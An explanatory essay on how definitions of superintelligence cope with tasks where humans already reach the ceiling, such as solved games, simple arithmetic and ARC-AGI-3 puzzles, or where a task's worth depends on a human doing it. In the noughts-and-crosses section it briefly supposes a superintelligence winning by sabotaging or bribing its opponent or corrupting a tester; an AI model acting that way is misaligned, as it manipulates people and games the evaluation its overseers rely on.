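# Tasks AI cannot win: human-ceiling tasks, tasks valued for being done by humans, and "essentially all" definitions of superintelligence

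## Definitions of superintelligence and the two kinds of task that trouble them

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that is far better than people at thinking work in general, rather than at one job such as chess. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an open statement against building one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes such a system as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A signatory writing in Asia Times took the phrase literally, as the engineering goal of the leading AI companies.

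The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The demand has more than 71,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the media figure Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security advisor. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

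The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" appears in a paragraph of context above that demand, not in the demand itself, and describes what the companies are trying to build. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, used a looser definition: AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, without the word "significantly". "Most" is a far lower bar than "essentially all", and since the institute used both in one campaign, it probably didn't intend either as a legal definition.

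*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek to ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban needs a threshold definition, which sets out what a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent under the law. Suppose a legislature copied the Statement's wording into a statute. A developer could then argue that the law does not apply to its system, because the system can only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old and no future system will do better. One children's game can't support that argument, since "essentially all" leaves room for exceptions, but a long enough list of such tasks might.

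### Sixty years of similar wording

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good did not qualify "all". Read literally, activity by activity, the definition fails because noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity and nothing can far surpass a careful player at it. But Good's argument depends only on the machine's superiority at designing machines. Good reasoned that this is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. That would still follow if there were many other activities at which the machine did not far surpass people.

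The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, written in 1997) loosened the requirement of breadth. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. The definition leaves open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So Bostrom did not intend enormous ability in some fields to make up for weakness in many others.

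In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote this definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with Bostrom's caveat that it is tentative. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the lines that follow, in which Bostrom again takes no position on how the system works internally or whether it has subjective experience. Bostrom has also written of minds that outperform ours "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) singled out this version in a Gresham College lecture and noted that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

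The 2014 wording is looser than the Statement's. A domain is broader than a task, so a system could greatly exceed people in the domain of games even if it only draws with them at noughts and crosses. The words "of interest" also allow a reader to exclude trivial domains, although they don't specify whose interest counts. The Statement allows for exceptions only through the word "essentially".

### The four pieces of a definition

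Definitions like these have four parts: the comparison, the margin, the people AI is compared with, and the range of tasks. A small change to any of them can greatly raise or lower the threshold.

Some definitions require an AI to "outperform" humans, which calls for a better result, while others require it to "match or exceed" them, so an equal result is enough. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can "match or exceed" human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, which METR also cites, uses "outperform". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* uses almost exactly Bostrom's range, "virtually every domain of interest", but applies it to "human-level AI", which only has to match people there. A system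 that plays noughts and crosses perfectly would pass a "match or exceed" test but fail an "outperform" test.

The margin is how much better the result must be. "Far", "much", "greatly" and "significantly" all set a margin without giving a number. "Significantly" is the most ambiguous, since it can mean "by a lot" or, in statistics, "by more than chance would explain". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) shows what a more exact approach would involve. Every task gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and the results come with confidence intervals. Scores like these make it possible to state the margin as a number.

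In practice, "all humans" means the best human at each task, because a system that beats the best beats everyone. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about machines able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. For the later step to superintelligence, Müller and Bostrom switched to "every human". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares superintelligence with large organisations of people. This choice makes the problem of easy tasks slightly worse, if anything. An organisation can give a task to its best member and have others check the work, so its score should be at least as high as that person's, which leaves less room for an AI to score higher.

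The range is the part of these definitions that has changed most, from Good's "all" to the press release's "most". It is also unclear how to count what the range covers. Müller and Bostrom admitted afterwards that they should perhaps have said whether "most human professions" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. Tasks raise the same problem. Noughts and crosses might count as one task among thousands, or for almost nothing if tasks are weighted by how much time adults spend on them.

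| Wording | Comparison | Margin | People | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | surpass | "far" | "any man however clever" | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | smarter than | "much" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | exceeds | "greatly" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Müller and Bostrom, superintelligence question | surpasses | "greatly" | every human | most professions |
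| Future of Life Institute, Statement | outperform | "significantly" | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hardin, press release | outperforming | none | all humans | most cognitive tasks |

Some definitions do not require AI to outperform humans at essentially all tasks. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their US bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar require only that it "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence by whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than by a task-by-task comparison.

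### Ceiling and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the best result that any agent could possibly achieve on it. Headroom is the gap between the best human result and the ceiling. If the best human scores $h$, the ceiling is $c$ and the margin is $m$, then even a perfect system wins by only $c - h$, and so no system can "significantly outperform" people when

$$c - h < m.$$

On a test of 200 questions where the best person gets 198 right, $h = 99$ and $c = 100$ on a scale of 100, so the headroom is 1 point. If "significantly" means at least 5 points, a flawless machine falls 4 points short, however intelligent it is in other respects. On a harder test where the best person gets 120 right, $h = 60$, the headroom is 40 points, and a machine that scores 65 passes. With this margin, the test becomes unwinnable once the best human score goes above 95.

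That verdict depends on measuring the margin in points. If "significantly" meant a tenfold cut in errors instead, a machine that makes one mistake per thousand questions would pass the first test, because the best person makes one per hundred. Statistical significance is an even easier standard to meet, because a long enough test can detect any real difference. If the machine never errs, six human mistakes on the same questions are enough for a conventional test at the 5 percent level. A person who errs once per hundred questions will make about six mistakes in 600 questions, and a person who errs once per thousand will make about six in 6,000. All these readings agree only when $h$ equals $c$ exactly, since then there is no error left to cut and no difference to detect.

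Whether a machine can outperform humans on a task also depends on what is scored. If speed counts, a machine that gives the same correct answers in a thousandth of the time has done better, so there was always room to improve on human performance. The Statement has no rule on whether speed counts.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for headroom to be small. A task can be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence does poorly. By "superintelligence" they mean a system with any amount of cognitive ability, constrained only by the laws of physics, so these limits also apply to every less capable system.

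Their own investigation is about the hard tasks, particularly predicting chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical climate records. Better instruments and models can extend that limit somewhat but can't remove it, because quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually grows into uncertainty about the weather. Calling a fair coin toss is a simpler case. The best possible success rate is 50 percent, which people already achieve, so $c - h = 0$, as in a game that everyone plays perfectly.

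Readers of the piece objected that being unable to predict far ahead need not severely limit what one can achieve. An expert pinball player cannot forecast the ball's path very far, but keeps the ball where the next flick will control it. Another reader complained that the piece conflates two claims, since some things could be impossible for any superintelligence while ample room remained to surpass humans overall. That second objection seems right, and it applies equally to easy tasks. A machine that can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses might still be a thousand times better than any chemist at chemistry.

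A human-ceiling task is one on which the best human result is at or very near the best possible, so nothing can do clearly better. These tasks test the Statement's wording more cleanly than chaotic systems do, because it is rarely obvious how close people have come to the limit with weather or markets, whereas anyone with some patience can work out the best possible result in a simple enough game and check that people reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, had noticed the difficulty by 2016 and allowed optimal play to count.

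### Tasks that need a person

Another obstacle, besides headroom, is the human-origin task, whose success or worth depends partly on a human having done it. For example, a machine could probably write a better letter of condolence to a widow than her husband's oldest friend could, with warmer phrasing and a better choice of memories (if someone supplied the memories). But a good part of the letter's worth to her is that the friend sat down and wrote it, and much of that worth would be lost if she learned that a machine had composed it.

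The formula needs one change to cover such cases. The ceiling $c$ is the best that any agent could do, human or not. Let $c_M$ be the best that a machine could do. At noughts and crosses the two are equal. With the condolence letter, a more thoughtful friend might have written a much better letter, yet $c_M$ may be lower than even the letter the friend actually sent. A machine can at least match the best human at a human-ceiling task, but at a human-origin task it may do worse, and then it fails even a "match or exceed" definition.

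Whether the machine loses depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to produce a text that comforts a grieving reader, a machine can compete on equal terms, and a fair test would hide the author's identity. If the task is to comfort her as her husband's friend, a machine is not eligible, but it is doubtful that this is a cognitive task rather than a relationship that involves some writing. Bostrom's definitions don't settle which description to use. They leave out consciousness and are based on performance, which favours the first description, but the 1998 version also includes social skills, and in social life people often care a great deal about who performs the task.

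Good's definition uses an unqualified "all", so a single task of either kind would make it impossible to satisfy. The Statement's "essentially all" allows for some share of exceptions, but nobody has put a number on that share. If the two kinds together make up more than the allowed share of cognitive tasks, no system, however capable, could ever meet the Statement's definition.

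## Noughts and crosses, draughts and poker: games with no room left to win

Games are a good place to look for human-ceiling tasks because, for some of them, the best possible result is known exactly. A game is solved when someone has worked out how it ends if neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) describes three levels of solving. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no method for reaching it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player can certainly win, but nobody knows how. A weak solution also gives a method that secures the result from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise, including those reached only through bad play.

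Even after a game has been solved, people may be unable to play it perfectly, because the method may fill hundreds of gigabytes. Noughts and crosses is unusual because its method is simple enough for a child to remember.

### Working backwards from the end

Call the players X and O, with X moving first. Score a finished game +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 if it is a draw. Now take a board with one empty square. Only one move is possible, so the position has the same score as the finished board it leads to. With two empty squares it is O's turn, and a perfect O picks the move with the lower score. With three it is X's turn, and a perfect X picks the highest. The same rule gives a value $V$ to any position $p$, where $q$ stands for the positions one move later:

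$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the final score} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_q V(q) & \text{if X is to move} \\ \min_q V(q) & \text{if O is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here is a position near the end of a game, with X to move and numbers marking the three empty squares:

```
O  X  O
4  X  6
7  O  X
```

Suppose X takes 4, which threatens to complete the middle row. If O replies on 6, X takes the last square, neither side has a line, and the score is 0. If O replies on 7, X takes 6 and wins, for a score of +1. A perfect O replies on 6, so taking 4 is worth 0 to X. Taking 6 is also worth 0, because a perfect O then blocks on 4. If X takes 7, the game is a draw whatever O does. All three moves are therefore worth 0, and the position is a draw.

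The rules allow only 5,478 positions, so a computer can repeat this back to the empty board in a fraction of a second, which gives the empty board a value of 0.

People can also check this by hand. X can always avoid losing, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. If O had a winning method, X could put a first mark anywhere, then copy O's method as if that mark weren't there, and both players would win, which is impossible. O can also avoid losing, by answering a centre opening with a corner and any other opening with the centre. After that, O completes a line when possible, blocks when necessary, and has to avoid a few traps. In the best-known trap, X opens in a corner, O takes the centre and X takes the opposite corner. If O takes a third corner, X's block creates two threats at once and O loses. O can draw by taking a side square instead.

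A ten-year-old can learn a perfect strategy for noughts and crosses in an afternoon, and no opponent can beat them if they follow it. The strategy covers every legal sequence of moves, so the opponent's intelligence makes no difference. The child can still get bored and slip up, which a machine wouldn't, but a careful person scores exactly what a perfect player would.

### Counting perfect play as enough

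Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence copes with this by adding a level to the usual scale. A machine's performance in a domain can be subhuman (worse than most people), par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (usually better than everyone, and always better than most), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence has to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. With $h$, $c$ and $m$ as before and $s$ for the machine's score, it passes when

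$$s - h \geq m \quad \text{or} \quad s = c.$$

The first condition is roughly the requirement in the Future of Life Institute's Statement. The second accounts for noughts and crosses without exceptions, so Yudkowsky can keep the word "all".

The five levels do not always come in the same order. The wiki page *relative ability*, which gives a longer version of the scale, notes that optimal play at noughts and crosses is not superhuman, because people can learn it with a little training. It adds that we can rule out strongly superhuman performance in a domain only if we know the absolute limit there. Solving a game reveals that limit, but nobody knows it for most tasks outside games.

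Yudkowsky's rule has a gap, though. On the earlier test where the best person scores 99 and the margin is 5 points, a machine that scores 99.9 fails both conditions, because it is neither 5 points ahead nor optimal. Yudkowsky probably didn't mean to exclude such a machine. A looser reading of "optimal" would include it, but someone would then have to specify how close to optimal a machine must be.

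Yudkowsky also remarks that a superintelligence could win a real-world game of noughts and crosses by sabotaging the other player, if it strongly wanted to win. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* likewise distinguishes the abstract game, which a player can explore completely, from a game against a human being, whom one might bribe or distract. The ceiling of a draw applies only to the abstract game.

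This probably doesn't help a definition like the Statement's. Bribing an opponent takes skill at persuasion, not at noughts and crosses, and people can do it too. A regulator who tested a system at the game would presumably insist on the rules. A system that won by corrupting the tester would fail the test, though the corruption would be a more important concern for the regulator than the result.

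### Rock-paper-scissors and predictable people

In rock-paper-scissors both players choose at the same moment, so the game can't be solved by reasoning backwards from the last move. The solution is a set of probabilities. A player who picks each throw with probability one third will, on average, win a third of rounds, draw a third and lose a third, whatever the opponent does. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the player's average score is 0. If both players do this, neither can do better on average by switching strategy. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and the average result it gives, here 0, is the value of the game.

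Random play also gains nothing on average. Suppose an opponent throws rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Always throwing paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, for a lead of about 100 wins after a thousand rounds, while random play finishes about level. People tend to be bad at producing random sequences (they avoid repeating themselves, for example), and a program that tracks their habits can beat them in a long match. To do that, the program has to give up the safety of random play, because an opponent who notices a pattern such as constant paper will start throwing scissors.

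A player's skill can be measured by their guarantee, meaning their average result against the toughest possible opponent, or by their results against real people. A person who rolls a die to choose each throw already has the best possible guarantee, and no machine can do better. Against real people, though, there is a lot of room to improve on random play. In a tournament full of ordinary players, a program that is good at spotting patterns should finish ahead of both the person with the die and the players who fall into habits.

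"Outperform all humans" could refer to the result a player can guarantee or to results against actual opponents. Even noughts and crosses leaves room to do better on the second measure, because a program that steers careless adults into traps will win more games than a careful ten-year-old who just never loses. A developer who argued that its system cannot outperform people at the game would have to use the first measure, or count only games against careful opponents. That seems a fair reading, since the ten-year-old is one of "all humans", but a court wouldn't have to accept it.

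### Draughts: Marion Tinsley and Chinook

Draughts, which North Americans call checkers, has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, so nobody could learn it the way a child learns noughts and crosses. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues report that Marion Tinsley, whom they call the greatest player who ever lived, lost only three times between 1950 and 1991.

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a draughts program called Chinook in 1989, aiming to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook earned the right to play for the title in 1990, and Tinsley narrowly won their 1992 match in London, according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007). Tinsley withdrew partway through the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but the group could no longer find out whether it was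 better than Tinsley. Solving the game was a way to settle the question in principle, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a perfect program never loses, whereas even Tinsley sometimes made losing oversights.

The proof works from both ends of the game. The backward part is like the procedure for noughts and crosses. The group's computers worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then used those results to work out every position with two pieces, and so on up to ten. That gave a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The eight-piece part first took the group seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month when they repeated it in 2001.

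A game starts with 24 pieces, and a database covering every position with up to that many would be far too big to store. So the group also searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached a position in the database. Captures are compulsory in draughts, which clears pieces off quickly. The search could also skip most positions, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. It covered about $10^{14}$ positions, roughly one in five million of the total. In 2007 the group announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

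Grandmasters had suspected for decades that the game was a draw. When the group compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, they found no mistakes in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human work. But Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had believed for 97 years White would always win. Chinook refuted that belief in less than a second. Schaeffer told the magazine that no living person could ever win a game against the full program, but that someone who played perfectly might draw.

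Tinsley was probably close to the ceiling but not at it. His three losses understate his mistakes, because a mistake loses the game only if the opponent sees how to punish it, and human opponents don't always see it. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the highest possible average score against a perfect opponent is a half, and a player like Tinsley might score only slightly less.

Tournament rules restore some room to win. Players find the standard starting position "boring", presumably because so many games from it end in draws, so organisers choose the first three moves at random. Some of these openings are much less balanced, and one of the 19 that the group solved for the proof is a forced loss for Black. The proof also guarantees only that a player can avoid losing. It does not necessarily contain the winning reply to an opponent's losing mistake, so a player who followed it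 alone could miss wins that a good human would find.

### Poker and the meaning of "essentially"

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and a limit on the number of raises. It has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible states, fewer than draughts, but the players can't see each other's cards, which makes working backwards much harder. Whether a player should call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and how often the opponent should bluff depends on how often the player calls. This means no position has a value of its own that a computer could store and reuse.

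*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that started with a poor strategy and improved it by playing against itself. After each pass through the game, it calculated for every decision how much more it would have won by acting differently, a shortfall the researchers call regret. Actions with higher regret became more likely on the next pass. In their version of the method, an action's running total of regret never falls below zero, so the program can return to an action that had long looked bad as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 1,579 passes and 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

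The result approximates a Nash equilibrium, and exploitability measures how closely. Exploitability is the average amount by which a strategy falls short of the game's value against an opponent who knows the strategy completely and always makes the best reply. It is measured in thousandths of a big blind (the basic stake) per hand, or mbb. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, so such an opponent would win, on average, about one big blind from it every thousand hands.

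Since 0.986 is not zero, the researchers could not say that they had solved the game outright. They announced in January 2015 that they had "essentially" solved it, and they gave the word a definition. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best reply to Cepheus. That comes to

$$200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70 \approx 61.3 \text{ million hands}.$$

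Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), and its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. One time in twenty, luck will move the average against a player by at least 1.64 standard deviations, which here is

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61.3 \text{ million}}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds} = 1 \text{ mbb}.$$

A strategy with an exploitability below 1 mbb therefore counts as essentially solving the game, because someone who played perfectly against it for a lifetime could not reliably tell it from an exact solution. On average, that player would finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead of Cepheus, but the standard deviation would be about 39,000, so Cepheus would finish ahead in more than one lifetime in twenty. Bowling said in the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) that such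 opponents "still cannot be certain they are actually winning".

The same idea would close the gap in Yudkowsky's rule if "optimal" included any performance that nobody could tell from perfection in a lifetime of testing. The threshold is partly a matter of choice, however. A thousand people who pooled their lifetimes of play could detect an exploitability about 32 times smaller, and Cepheus would easily fail that test. The poker definition also doesn't carry over to "essentially all cognitive tasks", where "essentially" refers to how many tasks a system may miss, not how close to perfect it is at one. Still, it is an example of researchers turning "essentially" into a number that others can check.

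People still play this game below its ceiling. Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus on a website, where visitors played about 3.6 million hands against it over two years. They took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for good ones. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from the bottom fifth and 87 from the top fifth, compared with a common benchmark of 50 for a professional playing a weaker opponent.

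The evidence about professionals, who play better than website visitors, is less direct. Polaris, an earlier Alberta program, narrowly lost a match against human experts in 2007, and a newer version narrowly won one in 2008. The table shows how several older programs did against Cepheus and how exploitable each one is.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
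|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

If the experts were about as good as Polaris 2008, they would perhaps have lost about 20 mbb per hand to Cepheus. This is a rough guess, because the matches were close and a player can do well against one opponent and badly against another. A loss of that size would add up to real money over a career but would be hard to see in a match, because luck alone leaves an uncertainty of about 31 mbb per hand either way over 100,000 ordinary hands.

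The table also shows again that the two measures of skill can disagree. Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable program on the list, yet it lost less to Cepheus than either version of Polaris did. A player can lose little to a near-perfect opponent and still be far from perfect, because that opponent isn't trying to find the player's particular weaknesses. Calculating a human's exploitability would require knowing what that person would do in every situation the game can produce.

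Unlike the random player at rock-paper-scissors, Cepheus beats people without studying their habits. Every choice does equally well against random throws, so an opponent can't make a mistake. In poker many choices are bad, and an equilibrium strategy profits when opponents make them. Experts were right that the dealer should open with a raise rather than a call, and Cepheus opens with a call only 0.06 percent of the time. But some strong players like to make the last permitted raise in the first round of betting with many different hands, and Cepheus hardly ever does so as the dealer, even with a pair of aces.

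### How far Go professionals were from perfect play

Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved, and chess to take far longer, since its number of positions is roughly the square of the number in draughts. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computation showing that Othello, too, is a draw under perfect play. Go is larger than chess, with around $10^{170}$ legal positions on a full-size board, and nobody is close to solving it. It is still a useful test of how well experts can judge their distance from a ceiling, because Go professionals made such estimates before programs could beat them.

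Go professionals have estimated their distance from perfect play in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before the game begins. A contributor to a Go forum thread called *Human level far below the optimum* recalls an old anecdote about a top professional who claimed to be able to play God with a three-stone handicap. Another contributor thinks Otake Hideo may have said it. *relative ability* quotes a later, less confident version without naming the speaker. In that version, professionals had thought they were one or two stones below God, but after playing DeepMind's program AlphaGo they thought it was "more like three or four". Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of what professionals in general believed.

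AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, in games without a handicap. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the value of that handicap at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, and with it the match, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026).

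PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap, which greatly changes what the result means. Still, Shin did better than many would have predicted. Arbital had illustrated strongly superhuman ability with a Go program that beats the best human despite a two-stone handicap, but Shin won two of the three games.

At face value, the match puts Shin around two stones below KataGo. The gap to perfect play is probably larger, because KataGo is not perfect and it had only 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. Three games is a very small sample, but a total gap of three or four stones would fit the result, so the old boast about playing God on three stones may not have been far wrong.

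Yet people who are only a few stones from perfection lose almost every even game against the best programs. A contributor to the forum thread suggests that, near perfect play, someone might be rated more than 1,000 points below a perfect player who still couldn't give them a single stone. On the Elo scale, a player rated 1,000 points lower is expected to score about 0.3 percent. Go normally has no draws, so a small but reliable advantage in skill decides nearly every game, whereas in draughts most games would still be drawn.

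This matters for anyone listing tasks that a threshold definition should excuse. In 2015, Go professionals might honestly have said that they were within a stone or two of perfect play and that a machine could gain little more. They would have been roughly right about the gap in stones, but a machine was about to start winning nearly all the games.

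## Adding, counting and puzzles that people already get right

The sum of 47 and 38 is 85, and no amount of intelligence can produce a better answer. The same is true of counting the letters in a word or copying a telephone number. These look like human-ceiling tasks, and they far outnumber solved games, so they could add many more exceptions to "essentially all". But people make mistakes when these tasks get long enough, and a column of figures can be any length, whereas a game of noughts and crosses ends after at most nine moves.

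### How often people slip

Human reliability analysis is a branch of engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes at simple steps. Much of it began in nuclear power, where engineers wanted to include operators' slips when calculating accident risk. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) describes a method called THERP, which breaks a job into small steps and assigns each an error rate. Jeremy Williams's HEART method, from 1986, starts with error rates for a few broad kinds of task and multiplies them when conditions are bad. For example, a severe shortage of time multiplies the rate by up to 11.

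Many of the figures in both methods are expert estimates rather than counts. In studies of data entry, researchers can count errors by comparing what a typist entered with the original form. Garza and colleagues pooled such studies in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*.

| Step | Errors per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a digital display of up to four digits | 1 | THERP |
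| Copying a digit or letter from a longer string | 1 | THERP |
| Reading a dial with a needle | 3 | THERP |
| A routine, practised task done quickly | 20 | HEART |
| A very familiar task, done with great care and time to correct mistakes | 0.4 | HEART |
| Typing a value into a database once | 2.9 | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing it twice and comparing | 1.4 | Garza and colleagues |

People may do worse at arithmetic. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used a rate of 3 errors per 100 simple calculations for people who look over their work but don't redo it on a fresh sheet. A good bookkeeper would presumably do better. Counting letters is also harder than it sounds. The psychologist Alice Healy showed in 1976 that people marking every "t" in a passage tend to miss the one in "the", apparently because they read such a common word as a unit.

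If each step has a probability $p$ of a slip, and slips are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ steps without one is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose someone copies 400 five-digit numbers, which is 2,000 digits, and errs once per 1,000 digits. Then

$$(1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.135,$$

so the copy is perfect about 13.5 percent of the time, or roughly one time in seven. At 0.4 errors per 1,000, HEART's rate for very familiar work done with great care, it would still be perfect only 45 percent of the time. An ordinary computer would get it right practically every time.

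People can reduce errors a lot by checking each other's work. THERP assumes that a checker working from written material misses about one error in ten. That would leave one error per 10,000 digits and raise the chance of a perfect copy to about 82 percent. Two people who copied the list separately and compared results should do far better, because an error would survive only if both made the same one at the same digit. Yet in the clinical data, typing everything twice only about halved the error rate. This comparison is rough because the pooled studies differ in many ways, but two typists can easily misread the same bad handwriting in the same way, so their errors aren't always independent.

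So a person is at the ceiling on one short sum, but well below it on a long column, even with help.

### Whether speed and cost count

A tester could score addition by whether one answer is right, by the error rate over thousands of answers, by the time taken or by the cost. A machine could beat people on every measure except the first, where people can already get a perfect score.

A natural objection is that speed and cost have nothing to do with outperforming someone at a cognitive task. Pocket calculators were already faster than accountants in the 1970s, but few people concluded that calculators were better at thinking. If speed counted, there would also be no human-ceiling tasks left. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but a program would outperform them by choosing a perfect move in a millisecond. And a system with exactly the abilities of a competent person, run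 a thousand times faster, would "significantly outperform all humans" at any task where competence is enough.

But people do treat speed as part of cognitive performance. Chess has clocks, many intelligence tests have time limits, and an interpreter who needs an hour per sentence is bad at the job. Bostrom's 2014 book also counts speed as one route to superintelligence, where an intellect can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. Counting speed seems sensible for a law meant to prevent danger, because a system that does a year of expert work in a day could be extremely dangerous even if none of that work is better than an expert's.

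The case for counting error rates is stronger, since the purpose of adding is to get the right answer. Someone who is right 999 times in 1,000 is worse at addition than a machine that is right every time, regardless of speed. The case for counting cost is weak, because cost depends on wages and electricity prices as well as on ability. A price cut could make a system a superintelligence without changing what it can do. A drafter who wants speed to count should say so in the text, and should probably leave cost out.

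### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, had to make choices of this kind when it designed a test around puzzles that people can already solve. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games, called environments, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out how to finish each level by pressing buttons or clicking on cells and seeing what changes. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

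When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve 100 percent of the environments, while the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Eight months later, a model scored 100 percent. The meaning of these percentages depends on how the test is scored.

Finishing a level earns credit according to how few actions the player took. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a move or a click. Thinking is free, so a model that reasons for an hour before each move loses nothing by it. If $h$ is here the human baseline for a level, in actions, and $a$ is the number the AI took, the score for that level is

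$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right).$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. (The paper prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow about 132 percent, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give a maximum of 115 percent.) The score for an environment is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished, so an AI that finishes the first four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent. The final score is the average over all environments, with a maximum of 100 percent.

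The baseline $h$ comes from members of the public who had not seen the game before. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and uses the middle count, or the higher of the middle two. It originally used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the baseline depend partly on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. The same update raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 percent, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game.

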